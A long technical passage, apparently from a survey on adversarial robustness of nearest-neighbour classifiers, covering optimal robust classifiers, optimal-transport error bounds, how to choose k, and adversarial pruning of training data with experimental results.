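The choice of target matters little when few inputs lie near the boundary. Chowdhury and Urner define the margin rate Φ(r) as the share of inputs within r of a point that the margin-canonical classifier labels differently. That classifier's robust error is at most its ordinary error plus Φ(r). No classifier has a lower ordinary error, and robust error is never below ordinary error, so the margin-canonical classifier is within Φ(r) of the best possible astuteness, and any r-optimal classifier is within Φ(r) of the best possible accuracy.

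The two classifiers can have similar scores and still label many inputs differently. If labels are deterministic, they disagree on at most a fraction Φ(r) of the inputs, but with random labels they can disagree on half of them even when Φ(r) is tiny. They can also disagree this much with deterministic labels if r is slightly too large. For example, with only the left pair of points and r just above 0.1, the r-optimal classifier must mislabel one of the two points.

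*Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) defines the same quantity for any classifier and calls it the boundary susceptibility probability. It proves that a classifier's robust error exceeds the Bayes-optimal error by its ordinary excess error plus this probability, up to constant factors.

Chowdhury and Urner put a local target into practice by giving each training example its own radius, equal to a fraction c of the distance to the nearest example with another label. With c = 1/2, the radii are 0.1 on the left and 0.55 on the right, and balls around examples with different labels never overlap.

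### The least achievable error as a matching problem

The highest possible astuteness can be computed without finding the classifier that reaches it. In *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) start from the fact that an attacker can move a positive and a negative example to the same point if the two are at most 2r apart. Every classifier therefore fails on at least one of them.

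Suppose the two classes are equally common, and pair each positive example with a negative one so that as many pairs as possible are within 2r. If a share M of the pairs are that close, every classifier has a robust error of at least M/2. Bhagoji and colleagues proved that this bound is exact. For general distributions, the pairing is an optimal transport problem, which asks for the cheapest way to move one distribution onto another. Here a pairing costs 0 if the distance is at most 2r and 1 otherwise. If C is the lowest total cost, then

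least robust error = (1 − C)/2.

In the four-point example with r = 0.5, one of the two pairs is close, so C is 1/2 and the least error is 25%. For r = 0.9, both pairs are close, so the least error is 50%. These figures match the table.

The same theorem gives a formula for the lowest possible error when the two classes are normal distributions with means μ and −μ. If each coordinate has variance 1 and the attacker can move an input by at most r in ℓ₂ distance, this error is Q(‖μ‖ − r), where Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. With ‖μ‖ = 2, an attacker with r = 1 raises the lowest possible error from 2.3% to 15.9%. The best classifier is the same for every r up to ‖μ‖.

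That changes for an ℓ∞ attacker, who can erase any coordinate in which the means are at most r from zero. For example, if μ = (2, 0.5) and r = 0.5, the Bayes-optimal classifier uses both coordinates, while the r-optimal one ignores the second. The r-optimal classifier has a slightly higher ordinary error (2.3% instead of 2.0%) but a lower robust error (6.7% instead of 7.3%). Bhagoji and colleagues take this to explain why features can be useful for accuracy but harmful under attack.

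*Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings* (Pydi and Jog, 2019) gave a simpler proof of the transport formula and worked out optimal classifiers for several one-dimensional distributions. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) extended the formula to classes of unequal size. It also treated the attack as a game and proved that, in Euclidean space, the attacker and the classifier each have a fixed strategy that is best against the other's. The lowest possible robust error is therefore the ordinary Bayes-optimal error on the hardest pair of distributions the attacker can create by moving examples by up to r.

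Bhagoji and colleagues computed the bound for ℓ₂ changes to images from classes 3 and 7 of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, using 2,000 training images per class. Neural networks trained for robustness had a higher error than the bound, and the gap grew with r. Training failed completely beyond r = 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. The data alone therefore do not explain the networks' errors, though a better classifier may not be learnable from the available examples. The bound is exact only for the sampled images. It is too low on average for the distribution they came from, because the best classifier for a sample can fit that sample's peculiarities.

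### Whether an optimal classifier exists

The definition of the r-optimal classifier assumes that some classifier reaches the highest possible astuteness. This needs proof, because classifiers might get ever closer to a limit on astuteness without any of them reaching it. Awasthi and colleagues point out that Yang and colleagues, and Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, implicitly assumed that such a classifier exists, although neither paper's results depend on it.

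Awasthi and colleagues proved that an optimal classifier exists for two labels and any norm, provided that at least one class has a probability density. They added this condition in a correction, after first publishing the theorem without it. *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (2023) later removed the condition by a different argument, so an optimal classifier also exists for distributions on isolated points, such as the four above.

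Awasthi and colleagues also showed that some optimal classifier has every positive point inside a ball of radius r that is entirely positive. Relabelling a positive strip too thin to contain such a ball as negative doesn't reduce accuracy under attack, because no point in the strip was robust, and it can make nearby negative points robust. The same is true of negative regions, though possibly for a different optimal classifier.

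Several classifiers can be optimal under attack, and they can differ in important ways. For two normal distributions with equal variances, *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) reports that the optimum is essentially unique only if the attack radius r is less than half the distance between the means. It also cites a distribution whose Bayes-optimal classifier is unique but whose robust optimum is not unique for any r above zero. Uniqueness matters for methods that train by minimising a smooth substitute for the error. According to *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025), for certain losses such training is guaranteed to approach the lowest possible robust error if and only if the optimum is essentially unique.

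With three or more labels, a classifier that guesses at random can beat every deterministic one. Suppose three equally likely points, each with its own label, are at the corners of a triangle with sides of 1.9, and the attacker can move a point by up to r = 1. The attacker can bring any two of the points to a common location, so a deterministic classifier can be astute at only one of the three, and its robust error is at least 2/3. But no location is within reach of all three points, so a classifier that guesses evenly wherever two labels are possible has a robust error of 1/2, as long as the attacker cannot predict the guess. For two labels, *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) notes that some deterministic classifier is always optimal.

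The same work shows that the least robust error can jump when the data barely change. In its example, the attacker can bring three classes to one point, and the least error is 2/3. Moving the third class even slightly farther away reduces it to 1/3. Similarly, the least error for two classes exactly 2r apart drops from 1/2 to 0 if they are moved any farther apart. For this reason, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri's definition of r-consistency compares a classifier's astuteness at a radius slightly below r with the best possible astuteness at r.

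## Choosing k

How closely k-NN approaches the classifiers in the previous section depends on how k grows with n, the number of stored examples. If k stays fixed, k-NN becomes fragile wherever labels are noisy. If k grows faster than log n but k/n tends to zero, k-NN becomes about as robust as the Bayes-optimal classifier.

### A fixed k fails where labels are noisy

Suppose η(x) = 0.9 everywhere, so each example has a 10% chance of being negative. The Bayes-optimal classifier always predicts positive, so its accuracy is 90% and no attack can change its output. With plenty of data, 1-NN reaches an accuracy of 82% and 3-NN reaches 88%. But as the classifier stores more examples, the nearest negative one gets closer to any given input, so the astuteness of 1-NN falls towards zero at every radius.

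Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri proved that the same happens for every fixed k. Their theorem applies to any point x in the support where η is continuous and strictly between 0 and 1, provided that the inputs have a probability density. As n grows, the robustness radius at x converges to zero in probability. The proof has four steps:

1. Choose a small distance ε and place m disjoint balls with their centres within ε of x.
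2. With enough data, every ball contains at least k stored examples. The k nearest neighbours of each centre then lie inside its own ball, so no two centres share a neighbour and their votes are independent.
3. Let q be the smallest value of 1 − η in the balls. The k neighbours of a given centre are all negative with probability at least qᵏ, so this happens in at least one ball with probability at least 1 − (1 − qᵏ)ᵐ. This approaches 1 as m grows, and the same argument produces a ball whose centre has only positive neighbours.
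4. The classifier now gives different labels to two points within ε of x. Whatever it predicts at x, one of them has the other label, so the robustness radius at x is at most ε.

When η = 0.9, each neighbour is negative with probability q = 0.1. A 95% chance of finding a ball whose k points are all negative requires searching 29 balls for k = 1 and about 2,995 for k = 3. Each additional neighbour multiplies the number of balls by about ten.

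Assuming unanimous votes simplifies the proof, but an attacker needs only a majority. The table gives the number of balls for both cases. The last column gives the expected number of groups of k consecutive examples with a negative majority, assuming a million examples on a line.

| k | Balls for a unanimous negative vote | Balls for a negative majority | Wrong groups among a million examples |
|---|---|---|---|
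| 1 | 29 | 29 | 100,000 |
| 3 | 2,995 | 106 | 28,000 |
| 5 | 299,572 | 349 | 8,560 |
| 9 | 3.0 billion | 3,362 | 891 |
| 27 | about 3 × 10²⁷ | 53 million | 0.06 |

A modest k therefore helps a great deal on a data set of fixed size. The theorem applies when the data set keeps growing while k stays fixed.

### Why the threshold is log n

The chance that a group of k neighbours outvotes the more likely label falls roughly like e^(−kD), where

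D = −½ ln(4η(1 − η)).

On a line there are about n groups, so the expected number of wrong groups is roughly n · e^(−kD). This number grows with n if k is below the cut-off (ln n)/D, and shrinks to zero if k is a larger multiple of ln n. For η = 0.9, D is about 0.51 and the cut-off is about 2 ln n, or 27 for a million examples. For η = 0.6, D is about 0.02 and the cut-off is about 49 ln n, or 677 for a million examples. The cut-off rises without limit as η approaches one half, so no fixed multiple of ln n is enough for every input.

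In 2021, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri sharpened this by proving that, if k/n shrinks to zero, k-NN converges to the neighbourhood-preserving Bayes classifier on every distribution if and only if k grows faster than log n. Their proof assumes that η is continuous. Convergence here means that, for every κ below 1, astuteness approaches the Bayes-optimal accuracy when the attacker must stay within a reduced version of the region V_x, set by κ. For a positive x, the reduced region contains the points whose distance to x is less than κ times their distance to the set where η ≤ 1/2.

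Their counterexample for slower growth of k has inputs uniform between 0 and 1 and η(x) = x. The Bayes-optimal boundary is at 0.5, and the best accuracy is 75%. Suppose k = 10 ln n. Between 0.3 and 0.35, negative labels are more common, but D is less than 1/10, so the number of separate groups of k examples grows faster than the chance of a wrong vote falls. For large n, some point in this interval is very likely to receive a positive prediction. For κ = 1/2, the permitted region of every input between 0.3 and 0.325 contains the whole interval from 0.3 to 0.35, so none of these inputs is astute. They make up 2.5% of the data however large n becomes. The same argument works for larger multiples of ln n, using an interval closer to 0.5.

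The proof that faster growth is enough relies on counting. As an input moves through d-dimensional space, its set of k nearest neighbours changes, but the number of different sets is at most a constant times n^(d+3). This is far below the number of ways to choose k examples from n when k is large. If every example in a set has η of at least 1/2 + Δ, the set votes wrongly with probability at most e^(−2kΔ²). The chance that any such set votes wrongly is therefore at most a constant times

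n^(d+3) · e^(−2kΔ²),

which shrinks to zero for every Δ above zero once k grows faster than log n.

Ordinary accuracy requires only that the vote at a typical input is right, so k can grow arbitrarily slowly with the size of the training set. Robustness requires the vote to be right at every input an attacker can reach, because a single wrong vote is enough for an attack to succeed. Statisticians call a guarantee that covers all the local votes at once uniform convergence.

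### The older square-root rate

Three years earlier, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri had obtained a guarantee for a much larger k, of order √(dn log n). They also used uniform convergence, to show that with high probability the average label in every ball containing k examples is close to its expected value. The classifier then agrees with the Bayes-optimal one at every point around x, as long as η is bounded away from one half there.

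The table compares the two growth rates for d = 10, ignoring constants.

| Stored examples n | ln n | √(dn ln n) | The square-root rate as a share of n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7 | 263 | 26% |
| 10,000 | 9 | 960 | 10% |
| 1 million | 14 | about 11,750 | 1.2% |
| 100 million | 18 | about 135,700 | 0.14% |

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri considered their rate too high for practical use and left open whether it was necessary. One of their experiments used a training set of 2,000 images of handwritten 1s and 7s, with 784 pixels each. For these data the formula gives about 3,450 neighbours, which is more than the number of training images.

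However, the constants matter, so 14 neighbours are not a safe choice for a million examples. With d = 10, the counting bound above becomes informative only when k exceeds about 560 for inputs with η = 0.9, and about 9,000 for those with η = 0.6. The bound is cautious, so these values may be much larger than necessary, but knowing that k must grow faster than log n isn't enough to choose k for a given dataset.

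The two theorems also require robustness over different regions. The 2018 theorem fixes a radius r and requires k-NN to be robust wherever the Bayes-optimal classifier is robust at that radius. The 2021 theorem gives each input its own region, which usually ends halfway to the nearest data of the other class. In the example with η(x) = x, the Bayes-optimal classifier has a robustness radius of 0.3 at x = 0.2, but V_x extends only 0.15 towards the boundary. The later theorem therefore doesn't directly answer the question that Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri left open.

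The counting argument covers every set of neighbours at once, so it also works when the permitted region is a ball of radius r. The 2018 proof also supports a smaller k than its theorem requires. The proof leads to a quadratic inequality in √(k/n), but the printed condition has k/n instead. Since k/n is smaller than its square root, the printed condition is stricter than necessary and the theorem remains true. With the square root restored, k needs to be only of order d log n / Δ², where Δ is the margin between η and one half.

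Growth of log n is also too slow for the fixed-radius target. For η(x) = x and r = 0.1, the share of inputs with a robustness radius of at least r approaches these limits:

| Choice of k | Share of robust inputs in the limit |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 0% |
| ln n | 0% |
| 10 ln n | 37% |
| 100 ln n | 66% |
| Faster than ln n, with k/n shrinking to zero | 80% |
| Bayes-optimal classifier | 80% |

Neither theorem guarantees that k-NN approaches the r-optimal classifier, the one with the highest possible astuteness at radius r. In the oscillating example of the previous section, k-NN with k between these rates approaches the Bayes-optimal classifier and its astuteness approaches zero, although k = n would achieve an astuteness of one half. To guarantee that astuteness approaches the highest possible value on every distribution, we need to do more than choose k, such as pruning the training data first.

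### When one neighbour is enough

A fixed k fails when labels are noisy because examples with different labels then lie close together. If the classes are r-separated, meaning that differently labelled examples are always more than 2r apart, even k = 1 is enough. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2020) proved that in this case k-NN is r-consistent for any k such that k/n shrinks to zero.

With enough data, some stored positive example lies within a small distance γ of a positive input x. If an attacker moves the input by at most r − γ, it is still within r of that example, while every negative example is more than r + γ away. The nearest example is therefore positive, so the 1-NN prediction doesn't change. For larger k, the same argument requires k stored examples within γ of x.

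This is consistent with the result for fixed k, which excludes points where η is exactly 0 or 1. *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019) draws the same contrast and describes its result for 1-NN when labels are certain as complementary to Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri's. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri also tested the prediction on two noiseless half-moon shapes in the plane. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, the astuteness of 1-NN approached 100% as the training set grew.

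One wrong label inside a class destroys the separation that the guarantee depends on. If 1% of labels are wrong at random, any given set of 299 stored examples has a 95% chance of including at least one wrong label. In a dense data set, the 299 examples nearest to an input may all be very close to it. With real data, it is therefore necessary to use a larger k or remove mislabelled examples, even if the true classes are far apart.

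### Choosing k on a real data set

Since the theorems give only growth rates for k, users have to choose its value by validation. They usually set aside part of the data, try several values of k, and keep the most accurate. This ignores robustness, so it can select a fragile classifier.

Zhang and colleagues propose validation under attack. They count the validation examples that each candidate classifier mislabels, either unchanged or after some change of size up to r, and choose the candidate with the fewest. They define excess error as the error under attack minus the lowest possible error without an attacker, and prove that the chosen classifier's expected excess error is at most twice that of the best candidate, plus a term that shrinks as the validation set grows. The guarantee requires that η is rarely close to one half, but it doesn't depend on how the candidates work, so they can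 be k-NN classifiers with different values of k. Zhang and colleagues set aside about n/ln n examples for validation (1,086 when n is 10,000), repeat the procedure on several random splits, and have the chosen classifiers vote.

They tested the difference on artificial data with 400 examples, using classifiers that fit a polynomial within each cell of a grid. The cell width, or bandwidth, controls smoothing, as k does in k-NN. The advantage of selection under attack over ordinary selection grew with r. Selection under attack left far fewer inputs within reach of a decision boundary and raised the ordinary error only modestly.

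Their theory also indicates how much more to smooth when there is an attacker. If η changes at a bounded rate, the best bandwidth in one dimension is of order n^(−1/3) or √r, whichever is larger. For r = 0.01, √r is 0.1, so the best bandwidth is about 0.1 for both 10,000 and a million examples, again ignoring constants. Without an attacker, it would be about 0.046 for 10,000 examples and 0.01 for a million. More data therefore stop reducing the best bandwidth once it reaches about √r.

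A region of fixed width contains a fixed share of the data, so the equivalent k would grow in proportion to n. That would be far more than the log n threshold requires and would break the condition that k/n shrinks to zero. The two recommendations differ because a vanishing k/n lets k-NN follow every detail of the Bayes-optimal boundary, while a fixed share smooths away details too narrow to survive an attack of size r. Zhang and colleagues proved their result for local polynomials, so for k-NN it is only a reason to include large values of k among the candidates.

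Validating k-NN under attack usually requires approximate attacks, which can make a large k look better than it is. Wang, Liu and colleagues, for example, computed bounds that did not establish whether 9-NN is more robust than 1-NN.

A safer procedure uses both a certificate and an attack on every validation input, which gives a lower and an upper bound on astuteness for each k. One k is demonstrably better than another on those inputs only if its lower bound exceeds the other's upper bound. If the two ranges overlap, a complete certifier can settle the comparison, provided r is small enough for it to finish.

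### What a large k costs

If k is too large, k-NN may never predict a small class. Suppose 1,000 examples are evenly spaced on the interval from 0 to 1, with positive labels below 0.1 and negative labels above it. With k up to about 200, k-NN keeps the boundary near 0.1. With k well above 200, the 100 positive examples can never form a majority, so the classifier labels everything negative and its error rises to 10%. This data set has no label noise, so the extra neighbours bring no benefit.

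High-dimensional data make the problem worse, because the theoretical rates grow with d. For the full MNIST training set, the square-root rate gives about 22,750 neighbours. The set has only about 6,000 images of each digit, so nearly three quarters of the votes would come from images of other digits.

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri also warn that a high k requires even larger samples and takes longer to run. Their own defence returns to a single neighbour for predictions and uses larger neighbourhoods only once, beforehand, to decide which training examples to keep.

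## Pruning the training data to separate the classes

A 1-NN classifier is fragile where stored examples with different labels lie close together, because the decision boundary runs halfway between them. If such pairs are rare or come from labelling errors, deleting a few examples can move the boundary away from the rest of the data. Pruning leaves the nearest-neighbour rule unchanged, and its added computation happens once, before the classifier makes any predictions.

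### Adversarial pruning

Yang and colleagues delete as few examples as possible, to preserve accuracy. Their method, adversarial pruning, takes a radius r and has three steps:

1. Build a graph with one node for each stored example, and join two nodes if their examples have different labels and are at most 2r apart.
2. Find a minimum vertex cover, which is the smallest set of nodes that includes at least one end of every edge.
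3. Delete the examples in the cover, and use any non-parametric classifier on the rest.

No edges remain, so the remaining examples are r-separated.

Suppose r = 0.1 and eight examples lie on a line, with positive ones at 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9 and negative ones at 0.45, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2. The graph has four edges, because the negative example at 0.45 conflicts with the positive ones at 0.3 and 0.4, and the positive example at 0.9 conflicts with the negative ones at 0.8 and 1.0. Deleting the examples at 0.45 and 0.9 removes all four edges, and no single deletion would.

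Pruning replaces the 1-NN boundaries at 0.425, 0.85 and 0.95 with a single boundary at 0.6, which raises the robustness radius of an input at 0.41 from 0.015 to 0.19. It also changes some predictions: inputs between 0.425 and 0.6 become positive, and those between 0.85 and 0.95 become negative. These changes are an improvement if the two deleted examples had labels that are unusual for their locations, but they cause errors if the examples came from small regions where their class is the usual one.

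With two classes, every edge joins a positive example to a negative one, so the graph is bipartite. Its minimum vertex cover is therefore the same size as its maximum matching, the largest set of edges in which no two share a node. One maximum matching here pairs 0.3 with 0.45 and 0.9 with 0.8. To turn it into a cover, we start from the unmatched positive examples, 0.1 and 0.4, and follow paths that alternate between unmatched and matched edges. The only such path goes from 0.4 to 0.45 and then to 0.3. The cover consists of the positive examples that are neither starting points nor on this path (0.9) and the negative examples that are on it (0.45).

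The Hopcroft–Karp algorithm finds a maximum matching in time proportional to m√n for n examples and m edges. Yang and colleagues found that the graph usually has few edges when r is small. Faster approximate algorithms exist for large data sets.

The previous section's argument for r-separated classes applies to 1-NN on the remaining examples if the classifier uses the same distance metric as the limit on the attacker. If an input lies within t of a remaining example with the same label, no change of size up to r − t alters the prediction. For larger k, the same guarantee holds if at least (k + 1)/2 remaining examples with the right label lie within t of the input.

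Researchers deleted stored examples long before they studied adversarial attacks. *Near-optimal sample compression for nearest neighbors* (2014) describes doing so to widen the gap between classes, which improves accuracy guarantees, and to shrink the data set. Shrinking alone doesn't make a classifier robust, because the smaller set must usually still classify every original example correctly, so an isolated mislabelled example has to stay.

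### Three or more classes

With three or more labels, the graph is no longer bipartite, and finding the smallest set to delete is NP-hard. A greedy method picks any remaining edge, deletes both of its examples, and repeats until no edges are left. The chosen edges share no examples, and any vertex cover must include at least one end of each, so the method deletes at most twice as many examples as necessary. Kontorovich and Weiss (2014), in *Maximum Margin Multiclass Nearest Neighbors*, had already used a greedy approximation with this factor to choose which training examples to discard for a 1-NN classifier.

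On the eight examples, the greedy method might delete 0.3 and 0.45, then 0.8 and 0.9, which is four deletions when the best solution makes two. The remaining examples are still r-separated, so robustness doesn't depend on finding the best solution, but accuracy may fall. If the best solution deletes 40% of the data, the greedy one could delete 80%.

Recent results settle how well a fast algorithm can approximate vertex cover on general graphs. Before October 2026, the best proven limit was a factor of √2, and the stronger limit of 2 depended on the Unique Games Conjecture, which says that certain systems of constraints are hard to satisfy even approximately. *The Mathocalypse* (2026), by the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, describes OpenAI's proof of that conjecture. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) also lists a proof, which does not use the conjecture, that approximating vertex cover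 within any fixed factor below 2 is NP-hard.

This limit doesn't carry over to pruning with a fixed number of classes C, because the labels provide information that a general graph lacks. Examples with the same label never share an edge, which makes a better approximation possible:

1. Give each example a value between 0 and 1 so that the two values on every edge add up to at least 1 and the total is as small as possible. This is a linear program, and it always has an optimal solution that uses only the values 0, ½ and 1.
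2. Keep every example with value 0 and delete every example with value 1.
3. Among the examples with value ½, keep the largest class and delete the others.

The resulting graph has no edges, and the number of deletions is at most 2 − 2/C times the minimum, where C is the number of classes. This factor is 4/3 for three classes and 1.8 for ten. For two classes it is 1, which agrees with the exact solution found by matching.

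### Keeping examples with confident labels

Two years before adversarial pruning, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri proposed a robust 1-NN that also deletes training examples, but first chooses some to keep. They considered keeping the largest separated subset and rejected it as unstable, even with a lot of data. For instance, if a positive and a negative example conflict only with each other, deleting either one leaves a subset of the same size, so the choice of which label remains is arbitrary.

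Their algorithm uses the surrounding labels to decide what to protect:

1. For each stored example, average the labels of its k nearest stored examples, where k = 3 log(2n/δ)/Δ². If the average is above ½ + Δ or below ½ − Δ, the example's confident label is the majority label. Otherwise it has none.
2. Protect an example if its own label matches its confident label and every stored example within r has the same confident label.
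3. Find the largest subset that contains all the protected examples and in which differently labelled examples are more than r apart.
4. Run 1-NN on this subset.

The experiments used Δ = 0.45 and δ = 0.1. With 2,000 training examples, k is about 157, and a label counts as confident only if at least 150 of those neighbours agree. A region where 90% of labels are positive will therefore rarely contain protected examples, so the algorithm deletes as few examples there as possible.

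The two methods can make different choices when Δ is smaller. Suppose a narrow strip contains 8,000 positive and 2,000 negative examples, and each positive conflicts with those 2,000 negatives and with 7,000 more outside the strip. Adversarial pruning deletes the 8,000 positives because it would otherwise have to delete 9,000 negatives. The robust 1-NN can keep positives in the middle of the strip, where the labels are confidently positive. It follows the Bayes-optimal classifier, which labels the strip positive, whereas adversarial pruning is the training-set version of the r-optimal classifier. Yang and colleagues did not prove that pruning approaches the r-optimal classifier, but Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri later did, as the next section explains.

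Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri's guarantee covers inputs in dense regions where η stays clearly above or clearly below 1/2 throughout the surrounding area. They state that, with high probability, every such input has a robustness radius of at least r − 2τ, where τ is a small margin. Their proof supports only r/2 − τ, because the algorithm separates the classes by r instead of 2r. If an input is within τ of a protected positive example, the nearest negative example may be only slightly more than r from that positive example, which puts the boundary between them about r/2 away. Running the algorithm with 2r raises the guaranteed radius to r − τ. Ordinary 1-NN has no such guarantee where labels are noisy.

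"Dense" means that the ball of radius τ around the input has a probability of at least order (d log n)/n. Without the constants, this threshold is under 1% for the two-dimensional Halfmoon data with 2,000 examples. For 2,000 MNIST images with 784 pixels, it is about 3. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, the theorem gives no guarantee for that data set.

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri compared the robust 1-NN with ordinary 1-NN on Halfmoon, Abalone (with 500 training examples) and the handwritten 1s and 7s from MNIST. Against the direct and kernel-substitute attacks, the robust 1-NN was more accurate on Halfmoon and Abalone at every attack size. On MNIST it was slightly less accurate against small changes and more accurate against large ones. At an ℓ₂ size of 3, the altered digits were ambiguous even to people, but the robust 1-NN still classified some correctly.

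All these attacks were heuristic, so the results may overstate robustness. *Robust Certification for Laplace Learning on Geometric Graphs* (2021) repeated the comparison on the same three data sets. Pruning greatly improved the nearest-neighbour classifiers in every case except Halfmoon under the kernel-substitute attack. But a classifier that spreads labels through a graph of neighbouring examples was more accurate under white-box attacks than any of the nearest-neighbour classifiers, pruned or not.

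### Adding adversarial examples instead

Adversarial training, the standard defence for neural networks, adds an adversarial copy of each training example, with the original label, to the training set. This usually makes k-NN less robust, because it places examples with different labels closer together.

Among the eight examples on the line, for instance, an attack moves the positive example at 0.4 just across the boundary to 0.43, and the negative one at 0.45 to 0.42. After adding these copies to the training data, the labels at 0.40, 0.42, 0.43 and 0.45 alternate between positive and negative. The input at 0.41 now lies exactly on a boundary, so its robustness radius falls from 0.015 to zero.

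Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri tested two versions of 1-NN with adversarial training. One trained on adversarial copies made by the attack under test, and the other on copies made by all the attacks in the experiment. On Halfmoon and Abalone, both were less accurate under attack than the robust 1-NN.

### The gain on nine data sets

Yang and colleagues compared the defences on the nine two-class data sets they had used for their attacks. They pruned with r = 0.3 in ℓ∞, and kept the copies used in adversarial training within the same distance of the original points. They used the exact region-based attack for 1-NN and the approximate one for 3-NN.

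The table gives the mean attack distance with each defence divided by the mean distance without it. A value above 1 means the defence increased the distance.

| Data set | 1-NN: adversarial training | 1-NN: robust 1-NN | 1-NN: adversarial pruning | 3-NN: adversarial training | 3-NN: adversarial pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian credit | 0.64 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 0.68 | 1.20 |
| Cancer | 0.82 | 1.05 | 1.41 | 1.06 | 1.39 |
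| Covtype | 0.61 | 4.38 | 4.38 | 0.88 | 3.31 |
| Diabetes | 0.83 | 4.69 | 4.69 | 0.87 | 2.97 |
| Fashion-MNIST 0 v 6 | 0.90 | 1.93 | 2.59 | 0.88 | 1.75 |
| Fashion-MNIST 3 v 5 | 0.83 | 1.05 | 1.19 | 0.83 | 1.15 |
| Fourclass | 0.93 | 3.09 | 3.09 | 0.89 | 3.09 |
| Halfmoon | 1.05 | 2.00 | 2.78 | 0.93 | 1.92 |
| MNIST 1 v 7 | 0.88 | 1.06 | 1.39 | 0.80 | 1.13 |

Adversarial pruning increased the distance on every data set, by a factor of 1.19 to 4.69 for 1-NN and 1.13 to 3.31 for 3-NN. Adversarial training reduced it in 16 of 18 cases. The robust 1-NN matched adversarial pruning on four data sets and did worse on the other five. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to the methods' targets, which are the Bayes-optimal classifier for the robust 1-NN and the r-optimal classifier for adversarial pruning. On the four tied data sets, the robust 1-NN probably had few examples to protect, so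 both methods would have deleted much the same ones.

The 1-NN figures measure distance reliably because the attack is exact. The 3-NN figures are less certain because the approximate attack may miss a different share of the wrong-label regions before and after pruning. Both sets of averages cover only inputs that the classifier labels correctly, so they leave out any loss of accuracy.

### What pruning costs in accuracy

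The next table shows how many training examples pruning kept for each r, followed by the accuracy of 1-NN on 200 test examples.

| Data set | No pruning | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian credit | 490; 80.5% | 484; 80.0% | 458; 82.0% | 427; 82.5% |
| Cancer | 483; 95.0% | 483; 95.0% | 473; 95.0% | 458; 96.5% |
| Covtype | 2,000; 72.5% | 1,904; 70.0% | 1,417; 68.5% | 1,384; 67.5% |
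| Diabetes | 568; 69.5% | 535; 70.0% | 379; 66.0% | 370; 66.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST 0 v 6 | 12,000; 80.0% | 11,509; 82.0% | 7,348; 76.5% | 6,000; 49.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST 3 v 5 | 12,000; 100% | 11,999; 100% | 10,477; 98.0% | 8,139; 94.5% |
| Fourclass | 662; 100% | 559; 96.0% | 453; 75.0% | 442; 56.5% |
| Halfmoon | 2,000; 92.0% | 1,702; 91.5% | 1,144; 84.0% | 1,004; 48.0% |
| MNIST 1 v 7 | 13,007; 97.5% | 13,004; 97.5% | 11,128; 96.5% | 6,783; 81.0% |

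At r = 0.3, accuracy falls by at most 4 points or rises slightly on seven data sets. It falls by 8 points on Halfmoon and 25 on Fourclass. One test example accounts for half a point, so the smallest differences mean little.

Some of the largest gains in distance come from classifiers that have lost most of their usefulness. On the diabetes data with r = 0.5, 3-NN gives every test input the same label and is right 66.0% of the time. 1-NN with r = 0.3 has the largest gain in the table, 4.69, but it is also right 66.0% of the time, no more often than a constant classifier. The method should behave this way when r is large, because a single class is always separated. Once most examples conflict, deleting the smaller class removes the fewest examples. A constant classifier may even be r-optimal at that radius, but it has no practical value.

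### Choosing r

Yang and colleagues used r = 0.3 for every data set because it balanced robustness and accuracy overall. Choosing r separately for each would have worked better. On Halfmoon, r = 0.1 multiplies the distance by 2.60 and lowers accuracy by half a point, while r = 0.3 raises the factor only to 2.78 and lowers accuracy by 8 points. On MNIST 1 v 7, r = 0.1 has little effect, removing only 3 of 13,007 images and increasing the distance by 3%. The 1s and 7s that pruning removes from this data set look alike.

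The radius that the classifier achieves can also be smaller than the chosen r. With r = 0.3, the mean radius for 1-NN was below 0.3 on all nine data sets, and only 0.075 on Fashion-MNIST 0 v 6. The guarantee of r − t is weak for a test input far from the remaining examples. It also requires voting and attacks to use the same distance, but these classifiers vote by Euclidean distance, while pruning and attacks use ℓ∞.

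A defender therefore has to choose r by measurement. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri chose the value that gave the highest validation accuracy against the largest attack in the experiment. This accounts for both accuracy and robustness, though a weak attack can still lead to a poor choice. Kontorovich and Weiss chose the width of the gap, and so the number of examples to remove, by minimising a bound on the classifier's error. Their bound covers only ordinary error, so the gap may be too narrow to stop an attacker.

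Binary features cause a different problem because, under ℓ∞, any two different vectors of zeros and ones are exactly 1 apart. If 2r is less than 1, pruning removes only identical inputs with different labels. If 2r is 1 or more, every pair with different labels conflicts, and only one class survives. Yang and colleagues avoid this by first applying PCA or another method that turns the features into continuous coordinates. But r then limits changes in the new coordinates, and flipping binary features may change those coordinates by more or less than r.

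### Recent work on pruning and its alternatives

Researchers have applied similar ideas to neural networks. The method in *The Easy Path to Robustness* (2025) trains on a subset of easy-to-learn examples, which encourages a smoother decision boundary. It improved accuracy under attack for both standard and adversarial training. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that adversarially trained networks fit hard examples only by memorising their labels, and that deleting those examples can make the networks more robust. The best deletion threshold is hard to find, much as r is hard to choose. Its proposed method keeps every example and softens the labels of the hard ones in proportion to their difficulty.

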